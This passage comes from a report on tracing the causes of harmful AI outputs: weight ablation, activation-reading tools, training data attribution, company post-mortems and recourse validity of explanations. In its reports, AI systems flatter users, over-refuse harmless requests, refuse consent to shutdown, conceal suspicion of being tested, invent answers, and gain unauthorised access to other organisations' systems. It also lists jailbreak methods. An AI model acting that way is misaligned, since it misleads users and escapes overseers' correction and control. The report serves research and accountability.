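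They then attacked the models in eight ways and scored each reply from 0 (a refusal or harmless answer) to 1 (full, useful compliance). The table gives some of the results.

| Attack | Model | Score before | Score after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Role-play instruction with translated requests | Llama 8B | 0.238 | 0.001 |
| 256 invented examples of compliance in the prompt | Llama 8B | 0.425 | 0.239 |
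| 256 invented examples of compliance in the prompt | Qwen 32B | 0.240 | 0.013 |
| Further training on harmless data | Llama 8B | 0.300 | 0.036 |
| Further training on harmless data | Qwen 32B | 0.224 | 0.153 |

The reduction was often nearly total, but two of these results were much weaker. Removing random weights of similar size from the same parts of the network did not have this effect, so the choice of weights mattered. Removing weights identified from one kind of harm, such as malware, also reduced other kinds, such as hate speech.

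Scores for mathematics, coding and factual knowledge changed little. Instruction following declined most, partly because the altered models refused harmless requests, including some questions about personal finance. When the researchers also disabled refusal, the altered models often answered harmful requests with incoherent text, so part of the improvement comes from making the model's output on these subjects incoherent. The models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the dangers, and training on 30 harmful examples largely restored their ability to comply.

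Orgad and colleagues claim only that these weights are necessary for much of the harmful output. The weights can't produce it alone, since a model with only these weights doesn't work. Refusing and complying also depend on largely different weights, which helps explain why a jailbreak can disable refusals while leaving the model capable.

The researchers also identified weights involved in emergent misalignment and removed them before training models on bad medical advice, extreme sports or risky financial advice. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, but it spread less to other areas. Removing the weights identified in the first experiment didn't have this effect, so "the model is misaligned" would be too coarse an explanation for both kinds of failure.

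The paper's findings are only background for someone who received one harmful reply. The scores average over hundreds of responses and show how a model can produce such text, but they don't explain why it did so in one conversation.

### Turning activations into words

Lists of features and weights mean little to most people. In 2026 researchers made progress on tools that describe activations in ordinary English. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced the best known of these, which uses two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation and writes a short description of it. The reconstructor receives only the description and produces a reconstruction of the activation. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction closely matches the original activation, on the theory that a description that allows a good reconstruction must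 contain the relevant information.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an activation oracle as a fine-tuned copy of the model that receives activations and answers a question about them. The oracle learns from questions with known answers, such as what a hidden system prompt contained.

A separately trained model produces these descriptions by reading the first model's activity directly, so they are not self-explanations, although they look like them. They can include things the first model didn't write. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the descriptions suggested that 16% of the time Claude suspected it was being tested, though it never wrote this down.

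Anthropic also tested whether the tool helps investigators. It trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, then tested whether an automated investigator could find the motive without seeing the training data. The descriptions raised the investigator's success rate from less than 3% to between 12% and 15%.

### Checking the descriptions

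The descriptions contain invented details. One cited the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text. A reader can catch such errors by checking the text, but not a false claim about the model's reasoning. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other methods.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to the training goal itself, because a description can help the reconstructor identify an activation while being wrong about what the activation does. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) likewise finds that the reconstructor and the model can differ in how sensitive they are to a claim.

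Training can make a verbalizer invent more details. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that training did not reduce the rate of false claims about the text in the original work. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that training made descriptions more useful for predicting behaviour but also increased the unsupported details in them. Chen's alternative trains the verbalizer on the whole range of activations that would fit a description. In three model families, this kept the gain in usefulness and slowed the growth in unsupported details.

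*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports the most relevant tests for users, run on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In one, a version of the hint tests, the researchers gave the model 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. When it got the last question wrong, they asked it again without the mark to see whether the mark had caused the error. They then had another model judge this from the descriptions, using 438 cases where the mark had caused the error and 438 where it had not. Performance improved over the first 100 of 500 rounds of training but not after that, and none of the researchers' changes to the tool helped.

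Another test used office tasks that were impossible because information was missing, and kept the cases in which the model invented an answer without admitting it. Some descriptions of the model's activations included phrases such as "mock license records". The tool also flagged about 1% of honest transcripts. If it flagged honest ordinary replies at the same rate, and one in 200 replies contained an invention, about two in three alarms would be false, even if the tool caught every invention.

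Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims in the descriptions by having a language model judge reward true statements and penalise false ones in a short final phase of training. Doing this throughout training had made the descriptions vague. However, the judge could check only claims about the text and what might come next. It was instructed to ignore claims about the model's inner state, the claims a user would most want to trust.

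Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested whether activation-reading tools help AI agents predict which changes to a prompt will change a model's behaviour. One true claim, for example, was that renaming two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" would affect whether a model misstated a function's range. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it changed it by at most 15. Agents with the tools did no better than agents that only read the transcript. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. If so, users won't be able to work out what to change from better descriptions of activations.

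Activation oracles give answers without any measure of confidence, as Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) point out in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*. When investigators could list the possible answers in advance, having the oracle score each one gave more accurate results and a better indication of which answers to trust. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) also describes blind spots, which are concepts that fine-tuned oracles fail to report.

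### Objections to internal explanations

Critics point out that these methods cover only part of what happens in a network. Dupre la Tour and Mossing examined a single middle layer, and Bazzani and Mossing found that some information was easier to read from earlier layers than from the one their tool normally used. *Methodological disaster zone*, a Stanford commentary, also complains that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines on a benchmark called AxBench. Researchers can reply that an incomplete explanation can still be useful, and that one feature accounted for most of Claude 3.5 Haiku's lost accuracy. But a partial explanation helps only when a few features cause most of the harm. If suppressing the suspected feature removes a tenth of the bad outputs, most of the explanation is still missing.

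Feature names are also open to dispute, because people or other models choose them. GPT-5 described the texts that most activated the "provocative" feature as long political argument, but it described the text produced by amplifying the feature as aggressive and incendiary, which fits the researchers' label better. A user told that a "political argument" feature caused a flattering reply would get a very different impression. The result of a suppression test doesn't depend on the feature's name, so a company should report that result along with the name.

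A finding about one model may not apply to the next. Orgad and colleagues could separate harmful output from ordinary ability mainly in models with safety training. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, which lacks explicit safety training, the separation disappeared once they disabled refusal. However, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work in which separately trained models developed nearly the same internal direction for emergent misalignment, though it also argues that such claims need a comparison with random interventions of matching size. Even if the general pattern recurs, somebody has to find and test the particular feature again when a chatbot gets a new model.

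These methods all require the model's weights, so people outside the developer can use them only on open models. The tools are becoming easier to use. Anthropic released verbalizers for several open models, with an online demonstration. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, released code and a demonstration for the J++ lens, which shows concepts represented in a model's intermediate layers. But when an open model gives a bad reply similar to a closed model's, it may do so for different reasons.

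### What developers now investigate

Companies that have the model weights have become less interested in explaining everything inside them. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving particular safety problems.

Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (3 December 2026) wrote that the team had long aimed to break models down completely into understandable parts. It now concentrates on work likely to affect safety within about 18 months, including catching bad behaviour that a model doesn't reveal in its writing and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much harder problems than earlier Claude models without writing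 out its reasoning, leaving less to read. Another is a series of incidents, some involving attacks on real people and systems. Lindsey sees a growing need for "legible public communication about the causes of misalignment".

This is good news for users, who need something much closer to an investigation of an incident than a complete map of a network. So far, though, the results mostly concern cases serious enough for the company to investigate. For example, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

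### What a user could receive

People who use an open model can try the public demonstrations themselves, though they need some skill to interpret the results and should treat them as hypotheses. Users of closed models can read whatever investigations the developer publishes, but they depend on the developer to explain their own case, since a deployer such as the shop usually doesn't have the weights.

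Brooks was using GPT-4o, and OpenAI could have started from a sparse autoencoder it had trained on the base version of that model. With his permission, it could have taken points in his conversations where ChatGPT endorsed the theory and generated many alternative replies from each. It could then have compared the endorsements with the more sceptical replies and suppressed the features that seemed responsible. If nearly every reply had endorsed the theory, the researchers would have had to generate many more to get enough sceptical ones for comparison.

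A useful result might have read: "A pattern linked to extravagant praise was unusually active in your chats. When we suppressed it and regenerated the replies, the share endorsing your theory fell from 90% to 40%." These numbers are invented, but a result like this would give Brooks a tested cause and a rough idea of how much it explained. He could use it in a complaint, and OpenAI could check whether the same pattern was affecting other people. He couldn't suppress the pattern himself, and he still wouldn't know how OpenAI's training had made it so strong.

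## Finding the cause in training and system changes

A model learns its patterns in training, so a full explanation of a harmful output may have to go back to the training data. Training data attribution estimates which training examples made a given output more likely. The most direct test is to remove an example, retrain the model and see whether the output changes. That takes one training run per example, and the largest datasets contain billions of documents, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate the result without retraining.

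### Estimating the effect of one example

The best-known estimate, the influence function, comes from statistics. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied it to language models with up to 52 billion weights. The largest model anyone had tried before had 300 million. Let f be whatever needs explaining, such as the log-probability of a harmful reply, and let θ be the model's trained weights. The influence of a training example z on f is:

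influence(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The terms make most sense from right to left:

- ∇L(z, θ) is the gradient of the model's loss, or error, on example z. With the minus sign, it gives the direction in which learning from z pushes each weight.
- H, the Hessian, describes how the average loss over the whole training set curves as the weights change. Multiplying by its inverse turns the push into an estimate of how far the weights would move, given that the other examples resist changes that make the model worse at them.
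- ∇f(θ) gives the effect of a small change in each weight on f.

In a hypothetical model with a single weight, let ∇L be −4, H be 2 and ∇f be 3. The influence is −3 × ½ × (−4) = 6. With N training examples, removing z changes f by about −6/N. If N is 1,000, the log-probability of the harmful reply falls by about 0.006, too little to notice. Removing a hundred similar examples would lower it by about 0.6 if their effects add up, nearly halving the reply's probability.

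The Hessian makes this hard to compute because it has a row and a column for every weight. For 52 billion weights, it would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, making it far too large to store or invert. Grosse and colleagues approximated it by treating the network's layers as independent and describing each layer with two much smaller matrices. They also had to compute a separate gradient for every training passage they considered, so they could search only a fraction of the data.

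"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" looks for the training passages that most influenced several outputs, including an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. In a model with 810 million weights, the most influential passages merely shared words with the refusal, such as "continue existing". In a model with 52 billion weights, they included a science-fiction scene with the computer Hal and a story about a man struggling to survive in a desert. This suggests that the larger model was imitating stories about survival. Influence was usually spread over many passages, though, so often no single document explains an output.

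The formula also assumes that training has brought the loss to a minimum, which rarely happens with large models. Grosse and colleagues acknowledged that influence functions can therefore poorly predict the effects of retraining.

### Checking the estimates

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) compared the estimates with actual retraining of small models. They trained one model on a full dataset and another on the same data without the sentences that could have taught a certain grammar rule or fact. To test the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, for example, they removed sentences mentioning both places. If only the first model learned the rule or fact, the removed sentences were presumably responsible, and a good method should rank them among the most influential.

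The results depended heavily on what the model had learned. For one grammar rule, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences were ones the researchers had removed. For facts, the highest share was 35%. In a model trained on Wikipedia, two-thirds of the top sentences mentioned only one half of the fact, such as Paris without France. Some of these may still have influenced the answer, since a model's answer can depend partly on how often a name appeared in its training data. But someone tracing a false statement this way would probably find many sentences that don't make it. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that this could lead to "unwarranted blame".

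### Removing the data

Developers can test whether certain training data caused a behaviour by removing that data and retraining the model. If the behaviour becomes rarer, they have evidence of the cause and a partial fix.

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models, is one of the clearest successes in finding a cause in training. Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri investigated OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2. During preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of responses with one marked as better, OLMo had started to comply with harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction. For example, it would write a message spreading false information about a competitor if the user also set a word limit.

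Xiao and Aranguri measured how the model's activations differed between complying and refusing, then looked for training pairs whose two responses differed in the same way. In the highest-ranked pairs, the response marked as better complied with a crude or explicit request and the other refused. Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs and retraining reduced harmful replies by 63%. Swapping the labels on those pairs instead of removing them reduced harmful replies by 78% but slightly worsened performance in mathematics. The responses came from twenty AI models, and removing the data from the four worst reduced harmful replies by 84%. Once the researchers had built the measure, ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 in computing time.

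*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) also used internal patterns. Influence functions that start from a single sycophantic reply tend to find examples with similar wording, so the paper replaced f with the strength of a pattern for the trait itself. Removing the examples this method ranked highest generally reduced unwanted traits at least as well as removing those ranked highest by ordinary influence functions. A simplified version scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with 1,161 seconds for an ordinary influence function.

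Other behaviours can't be traced to a small set of training examples. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its replies to unrelated test questions were misaligned. Removing the most influential fifth of the examples lowered this to about 40%, removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%, and removing a random fifth barely changed it. The influence scores were therefore informative, but removing the highest-scoring examples left most of the problem in place. Training on 5% of the advice was enough to produce roughly the full effect, much as several different sets of obstacles could each crash the simulated car.

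Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, had even less success. They tried to remove seven behaviours that a version of OLMo 3 showed after training on 25,000 example conversations, including a habit of telling users that their feelings are valid. Only about 0.2% of the conversations contained such statements, yet removing the 10% that their methods ranked highest worked no better than removing a random 10%. Deleting all the bold type from the training data didn't reduce the model's use of bold type. Refusal was the only behaviour they could reliably filter out.

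The researchers suspect that the model had already learned to behave like a typical chatbot in an earlier stage of training, and that the later conversations only brought this out. Training it on coding problems alone produced many of the same habits. Their experiment used a cut-down version of the normal training process, so the full process might give different results. If they are right, an investigator who examines only the last stage will blame the wrong data. Their result for refusal fits Xiao and Aranguri's, since both concern a model learning when to comply. Removing training data may work best when particular examples directly teach the behaviour.

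Developers can also look for problems before training. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026) passed about 260,000 preference pairs through a model and used the model's internal features to predict what it would learn from them. The researchers found that training would make the model praise users who asked nonsensical but profound-sounding physics questions, although general tests for sycophancy showed little change. Their interventions only partly removed this behavior. A chatbot could therefore pass a general test and still encourage a user with a grand theory, such as Allan Brooks.

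### Matching a reply to training text

Users of some open models can search the training data themselves. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that compares a reply from one of Ai2's OLMo models with everything in its training data, some 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. It works in five steps:

1. Find the longest stretches of the reply that appear word for word in the training data.
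2. Keep the stretches that are least likely to occur by chance, which are usually long or contain rare words. A reply of 458 tokens, the average in the researchers' test, leaves 23.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents containing each stretch, picked at random if there are more.
4. Merge overlapping stretches and duplicate documents.
5. Rank the documents by how closely their subject matches the conversation.

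The search takes about 4.5 seconds because the tool uses a presorted index, which lists every position in the training text alphabetically by the text that starts there. Users can click a highlighted phrase to read the text around it in the original document, and can often find the document's web address.

A match shows that the words were in the training data, but not that they caused the reply. Suppose a chatbot writes "You can return your coat within sixty days" and OLMoTrace finds that sentence on another shop's website. The model may have learned "sixty" from thousands of pages with different wording, and might have written the same sentence without that page. OLMoTrace doesn't test whether removing the page would have changed the reply. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matching documents as causes of the reply, or even as evidence that it is true.

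Finding no exact match in the training data doesn't rule out a source, because a model can learn a claim from a paraphrase. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a similar problem with code. Renaming the variables broke the exact matches into short fragments common to many programs, and OLMoTrace then did much worse than a rival method on passages longer than 15 tokens.

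Running the search also requires the full training data, so users of closed models can't do it. They mostly depend on a post-mortem, the developer's published account of what caused a failure and what the developer changed in response.

### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

OpenAI released the sycophantic update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put this down to focusing "too much on short-term feedback". The company published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. In a blog post of the same title, Willison called the first account "relatively thin" but compared the second with a good post-mortem of a service outage.

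OpenAI combines several reward signals when it refines a model. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

For example, suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. The honest reply scores higher on the main signal alone, but if the two signals are averaged equally, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.7 to 0.6, even though nobody intended to reward flattery.

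The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive results. The user trial was poorly suited to detecting flattery that users enjoyed, because its measures included thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of data used in the new reward.

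By Sunday 27 April, the company could see there was a problem. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, and to announce even small updates.

The suggested cause is plausible, but OpenAI called it an "early assessment". It published no measurements and no comparison between versions trained with and without the new signal. It also didn't say whether it had dropped the signal, only that it was revising how it used feedback. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought any use of thumbs-up data was risky. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (8 May 2025), Steven Adler asked whether the problem had gone away. OpenAI had withdrawn the update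 before Brooks's conversations later in May, so the update alone can't explain them.

### Grok's antisemitic posts

xAI, the company that makes Grok, has blamed changes to instructions and code. In May 2025, after Grok had brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, the company attributed this to an unauthorised change to the system prompt. It began publishing Grok's prompts.

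In July, Grok posted antisemitic comments and praise for Hitler on X. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI traced the posts to a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July that accidentally restored outdated instructions on how Grok should interpret users' posts. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* adds that the instructions led Grok to draw on existing posts even when they contained extremist views. The faulty code was live for 16 hours. xAI then removed it and published a new system prompt.

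Musk gave another explanation on 9 July, writing that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, pointed to a change xAI had made to Grok's instructions the previous weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Outsiders could see this change only because xAI published the instructions.

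All three could be partly true, but they need different fixes. A company that blames users will try to make the model harder to manipulate, while one that blames an instruction will delete it. Running the same posts through Grok with each instruction removed in turn would help distinguish them, but only xAI had the system as it stood that night. An instruction to be politically incorrect doesn't explain why a model would go as far as praising Hitler. Czopek thought Grok's training and the material it gathers had probably contributed.

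### Two post-mortems from 2026

OpenAI gave much better evidence when it explained why ChatGPT mentioned goblins so often. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or nearly 80 times as many per reply as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI then compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to the outputs that mentioned these creatures.

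The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training the mentions rose by nearly the same proportion when the prompt was absent. OpenAI also found many examples containing the words in later training data for GPT-5.5, some of which earlier models had probably written. The company didn't report training a model without the reward to confirm the cause. But this kind of spread can happen. When Goodfire's researchers put goblins into training data, the resulting model mentioned them in about half of its replies, even on unrelated subjects.

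OpenAI retired the personality in March, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so OpenAI added an instruction to avoid mentioning goblins to its coding tool, Codex. It also published a command that removes the instruction, so users can run Codex with and without it and see how much difference it makes.

The other account, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concerns a coding tool that seemed to get worse in spring 2026. Anthropic found three causes:

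- From 4 March to 7 April, the default setting made the model reason less before answering.
- From 26 March to 10 April, a bug affected sessions that had been idle for over an hour. It deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every later turn, which made it seem forgetful.
- From 16 to 20 April, an instruction to write less reduced the quality of its code. When engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time, one test showed a 3% drop.

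Anthropic listed the products and models affected, identified the version that contained the fixes, and reset subscribers' usage limits. Someone whose code went wrong on 2 April could therefore work out which faults might have been responsible. These were faults in settings and software, which are easier to isolate and reverse than an effect of training. Even so, Anthropic's tests didn't reproduce the problems at first, and the company credited users who had sent in specific examples.

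### How the accounts compare

| | GPT-4o sycophancy | Grok, July 2025 | Goblins | Claude Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does it name a cause? | Tentatively: several training changes combined | Yes: outdated instructions restored by a code update | Yes: a reward for one personality | Yes: three product changes |
| Does it show evidence? | A description, without measurements | The time of the update and a description of the instructions | Counts of words and an audit of rewards | Dates and one test result |
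| Does it identify who was affected? | Only roughly, from the dates | Only roughly, from the 16-hour period | Mainly users of one personality, then users of later models | Yes, by product, model and date |
| Can outsiders check it? | No | Partly, using the published prompts | Partly, using the Codex command | Partly, by changing the reasoning setting |
| Does it tell users what to do? | Set custom instructions | Little, beyond the news that xAI had fixed the fault | Remove the instruction if they like goblins | Update the software and choose a setting |

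The quality of these accounts doesn't match the seriousness of the harm. OpenAI gave more evidence about the goblins than about the sycophancy, which it admitted could raise mental health concerns. This is partly because it had only a week to investigate the sycophancy and several months to investigate the goblins, but it could have published a fuller analysis of the sycophancy later. All four accounts explain a general pattern, so a user still has to guess whether the fault affected a particular reply.

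### Why companies disclose so little

The security and commercial concerns that limit other explanations also apply to post-mortems. A detailed description of a weakness can help people exploit it in products that haven't been fixed yet. Sindlinger and colleagues note that methods for finding influential data could also help someone manipulate a model through its training data. Liu and colleagues warn that OLMoTrace can make personal information and copyrighted text in open training data easier to find. Competitors could also copy a company's choice and weighting of reward signals.

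Lawsuits also give companies a reason to disclose less. OpenAI's admission that it launched the update despite its testers' doubts informed the public, but it also helps anyone suing the company. Lawyers may advise against similar admissions in future, although incident-reporting laws and court orders can force some disclosure.

The strongest argument for disclosing more is that outsiders can find causes when they have the materials. Ai2 (2026) points out that Goodfire's researchers needed the preference data, the intermediate versions of the model, the training recipes and the tests. With only the finished model, they would have had to guess which stage was responsible. Ai2 builds open models, so it has an interest in this argument, but the results support it.

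Companies can also let outsiders check their account of an incident without publishing everything. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that, after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, OpenAI gave about 1,300 transcripts to two research organisations, which published their own analyses. OpenAI's report, however, left out the prompt it had given the agents.

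The reasons for secrecy don't justify withholding the dates of a fault, the versions affected or the signs to look for. OpenAI could have put a notice on conversations that used the April version of GPT-4o, saying that the replies might have been too agreeable and that users should recheck any decisions based on them. The notice would have revealed nothing about the reward signals, and it would have reached people who never read the company's blog.

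## Testing whether an explanation tells people what to change

An explanation can name a true cause and still leave someone with the wrong idea of what to do. In an example from *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026), a family applies for public housing in the United States. Its net assets are above the $100,000 limit, and it also owns a home it could live in. Under the federal rules, either fact alone bars the family. A language model, Gemma-4-12B, received the rules, the application and the decision. It correctly explained that the family's assets were over the limit and cited the right regulation. But if the family brought its assets under the limit and applied again, it would be refused again for owning the home.

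### Recourse validity

An explanation has recourse validity if the person could reverse the decision by changing only the facts it cites, while still asking for the same thing. For example, if a student's degree bars her from a federal Pell grant, applying instead for a loan she might qualify for would not count as reversing the decision.

In symbols, let x be the applicant's facts and D(x) the decision. Let C be the facts the explanation cites, G the facts that define the request, and Δ the facts in C that are not in G. Then:

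RV = 1 if some y exists with D(y) = allow and y identical to x on every fact outside Δ; otherwise RV = 0

In the housing example, Δ contains only the assets. Any y that differs from x only in assets still includes the home, so RV = 0. If the explanation had included both facts, RV would be 1, because a family with lower assets and no home qualifies.

To predict when explanations fail, Arunkumar defines a reason as a smallest set of facts that guarantees the refusal whatever the other facts are. The family's refusal has two reasons, {assets} and {home}. As long as the request alone doesn't force the refusal, RV = 1 exactly when Δ contains at least one fact from every reason. The proof has two halves:

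- Suppose Δ misses one reason entirely. All the facts in that reason stay as they were, and they guarantee the refusal, so no change to Δ can help.
- Suppose no change to Δ can help. Then the facts outside Δ guarantee the refusal by themselves, so they include a reason that Δ misses. It follows that if Δ misses no reason, some change to it must work.

An explanation that gives a single reason therefore works only if that reason shares a changeable fact with every other reason. This was true of one of the study's seven rule systems, which controls access to a code repository and bases all its reasons partly on the user's role. In the other six, at least 95% of the refusals with several reasons had no single reason that was enough.

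### How often models give usable explanations

Arunkumar turned seven sets of written rules into programs. Four control access to documents, code and servers, and three decide eligibility for US food assistance, public housing and student aid. The study drew 60 refusals from each set, 30 with several reasons and 30 with one, for a total of 420 cases. Twenty language models then wrote 141,750 explanations, answering each prompt five times. The standard prompt contained the rules and asked for an explanation of two to four sentences for an audit log.

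Another model picked out the facts each explanation cited, and a program worked out whether changing them could reverse the decision. Arunkumar labelled 200 explanations by hand, and 95% of the labels matched the automated verdicts. The table gives the share of explanations with recourse validity for refusals that had several reasons.

| Models | Standard prompt | Prompt asking for every reason |
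| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 open models, 8–21 billion weights | 23–70% | 55–91% |
| 4 open models, 27–32 billion weights | 44–97% | 84–98% |
| 4 of these open models, with more reasoning | 89–99% | 97–98% (two models) |
| 5 commercial models | 92–99% | 96–99% |

Larger models generally did better, but Qwen3-32B scored only 54%, while the similarly sized Gemma-4-31B scored 97%. Reasoning made a large difference. The four open models that Arunkumar ran with more reasoning had scored between 40% and 77% without it.

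All the groups did worse as the number of reasons rose:

| Independent reasons | Small open models | Small open models, asked for every reason | Open models with more reasoning | Commercial models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 89% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% |

When a refusal had four or more reasons, the applicant had to change 4.5 facts on average, so a short note could easily leave one out. The last row covers only 34 refusals. Arunkumar reran three commercial models on those refusals at a higher reasoning effort, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 93%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 reached only 78%.

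### Checking the outcome instead of the reasons

Most checks of an explanation test whether its reasons are correct. A check that detects missing recourse should score an explanation that gives recourse above one that doesn't. Guessing would rank half of such pairs correctly. For refusals with one reason, checking whether the explanation included a true reason ranked 93% of pairs correctly among the small open models. For refusals with several reasons, the same check ranked 49% correctly across all 20 models. Of the explanations that gave at least one reason in full, 37% would still have left the applicant with a refusal. Faithfulness tests, which check whether a stated factor influenced the result, would also pass the housing explanation.

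Three language models acting as judges did only slightly better when asked whether the reasons were true. They gave 84% to 89% of explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5, and their ratings ranked only 56% to 62% of pairs correctly. Arunkumar also had them rate whether the request would succeed if the person changed exactly the facts cited. On this question, GPT-6 Luna ranked 97% of pairs correctly and Gemma-4-31B 92%, but Qwen3.8-27B only 67%. The judges had the full rules, so they could work out the result of a change. A company that wants to use a judge this way needs to test it on cases with known answers.

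### Asking for every reason

Adding one sentence to the prompt that asked for every reason raised the scores of all 14 open models that had started below 90%, by 14 to 61 percentage points. Part of this gain is automatic, because an explanation that cites every changeable fact always passes. However, each small model gained more than it would have by adding the same number of facts at random. Their explanations grew from an average of 3.3 facts to 4.6, and most included more irrelevant facts.

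Asking three of the small models to tell the applicant exactly what would need to change made almost no difference. A model that stops at the first reason it finds will probably stop at the first remedy too. When Arunkumar put the full list of reasons into the prompt, the same three models averaged 95%. An agency that decides by written rules can compute this list, so it doesn't need to rely on a model to find every reason. But guidance to US lenders advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant, and following it would leave some people with an incomplete list.

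### Whether the advice works as written

Recourse validity is a generous standard, since an explanation passes if any change to the cited facts would work, even one it doesn't suggest. Arunkumar therefore also had a model extract the changes each explanation proposed, and ran the rules with exactly those changes. When three small models told applicants what to change, 25% to 34% of their explanations had recourse validity, but following the advice exactly worked in only 17% to 21% of cases. When asked for an explanation addressed to the applicant, 13 models gave advice that worked in 8% to 56% of cases, depending on the model. Nobody checked the accuracy of the extraction by hand.

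Advice can name the right factor and still fail if it omits or gets wrong how much to change it or in which direction. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) gives examples from a credit model. One applicant, who was using 99% of their available credit, would have got a loan by cutting this to 66% but not by cutting it to 55%. Another, who had a monthly income of 4,100, could have got one by earning at least 581 less.

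Arunkumar also tested whether six language models, acting as readers, would look beyond the reason they were given. When given one reason, the models chose facts that covered all the reasons in at most 4% of trials, compared with 11% to 96% when given every reason. This shows that a reader with no sign of a second reason may not look for one, though it isn't evidence about people.

### From written rules to harmful outputs

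The models in this study explained decisions that a separate program had made by written rules, not their own outputs. The percentages therefore don't measure how often a chatbot's explanation of a harmful reply gives recourse. The models also had the program's rules, but users have no such rules for a chatbot's internal workings. Without the rules, Gemma-4-31B's score fell from 97% to 58%.

The problem of several independent causes does carry over. Suppose the shop's chatbot wrongly tells customers they have sixty days to return a coat, and both an old returns page and an old system prompt contain this figure. The chatbot might give the wrong deadline in 99% of replies with both texts present, in 90% with either one alone, and in 2% with neither. An engineer who removes only the page will see the error rate fall slightly and may decide the page is harmless. If an explanation leads the shop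 to correct only the page, most customers will still get the wrong deadline.

In the Breitbart prompt, by contrast, several words probably caused the toxic text jointly. Removing one joint cause is enough to prevent an output, but when each cause is sufficient alone, users have to remove them all. A list of causes should therefore make clear whether users need to remove one or all of them.

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured a similar effect with long documents that repeat the same fact. For questions that four models had answered correctly, they covered the passage that was supposed to supply the answer. The models still answered 76% to 94% of the questions correctly. When they covered every copy they had identified, this fell to between 20% and 53%. The test used only 25 to 32 questions per model and concerned correct answers. Still, a false statement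 that appears in several places should be just as hard to remove. Neither test identifies which copy the model used, but someone who only wants to remove the false statement doesn't need to know this if they correct every copy.

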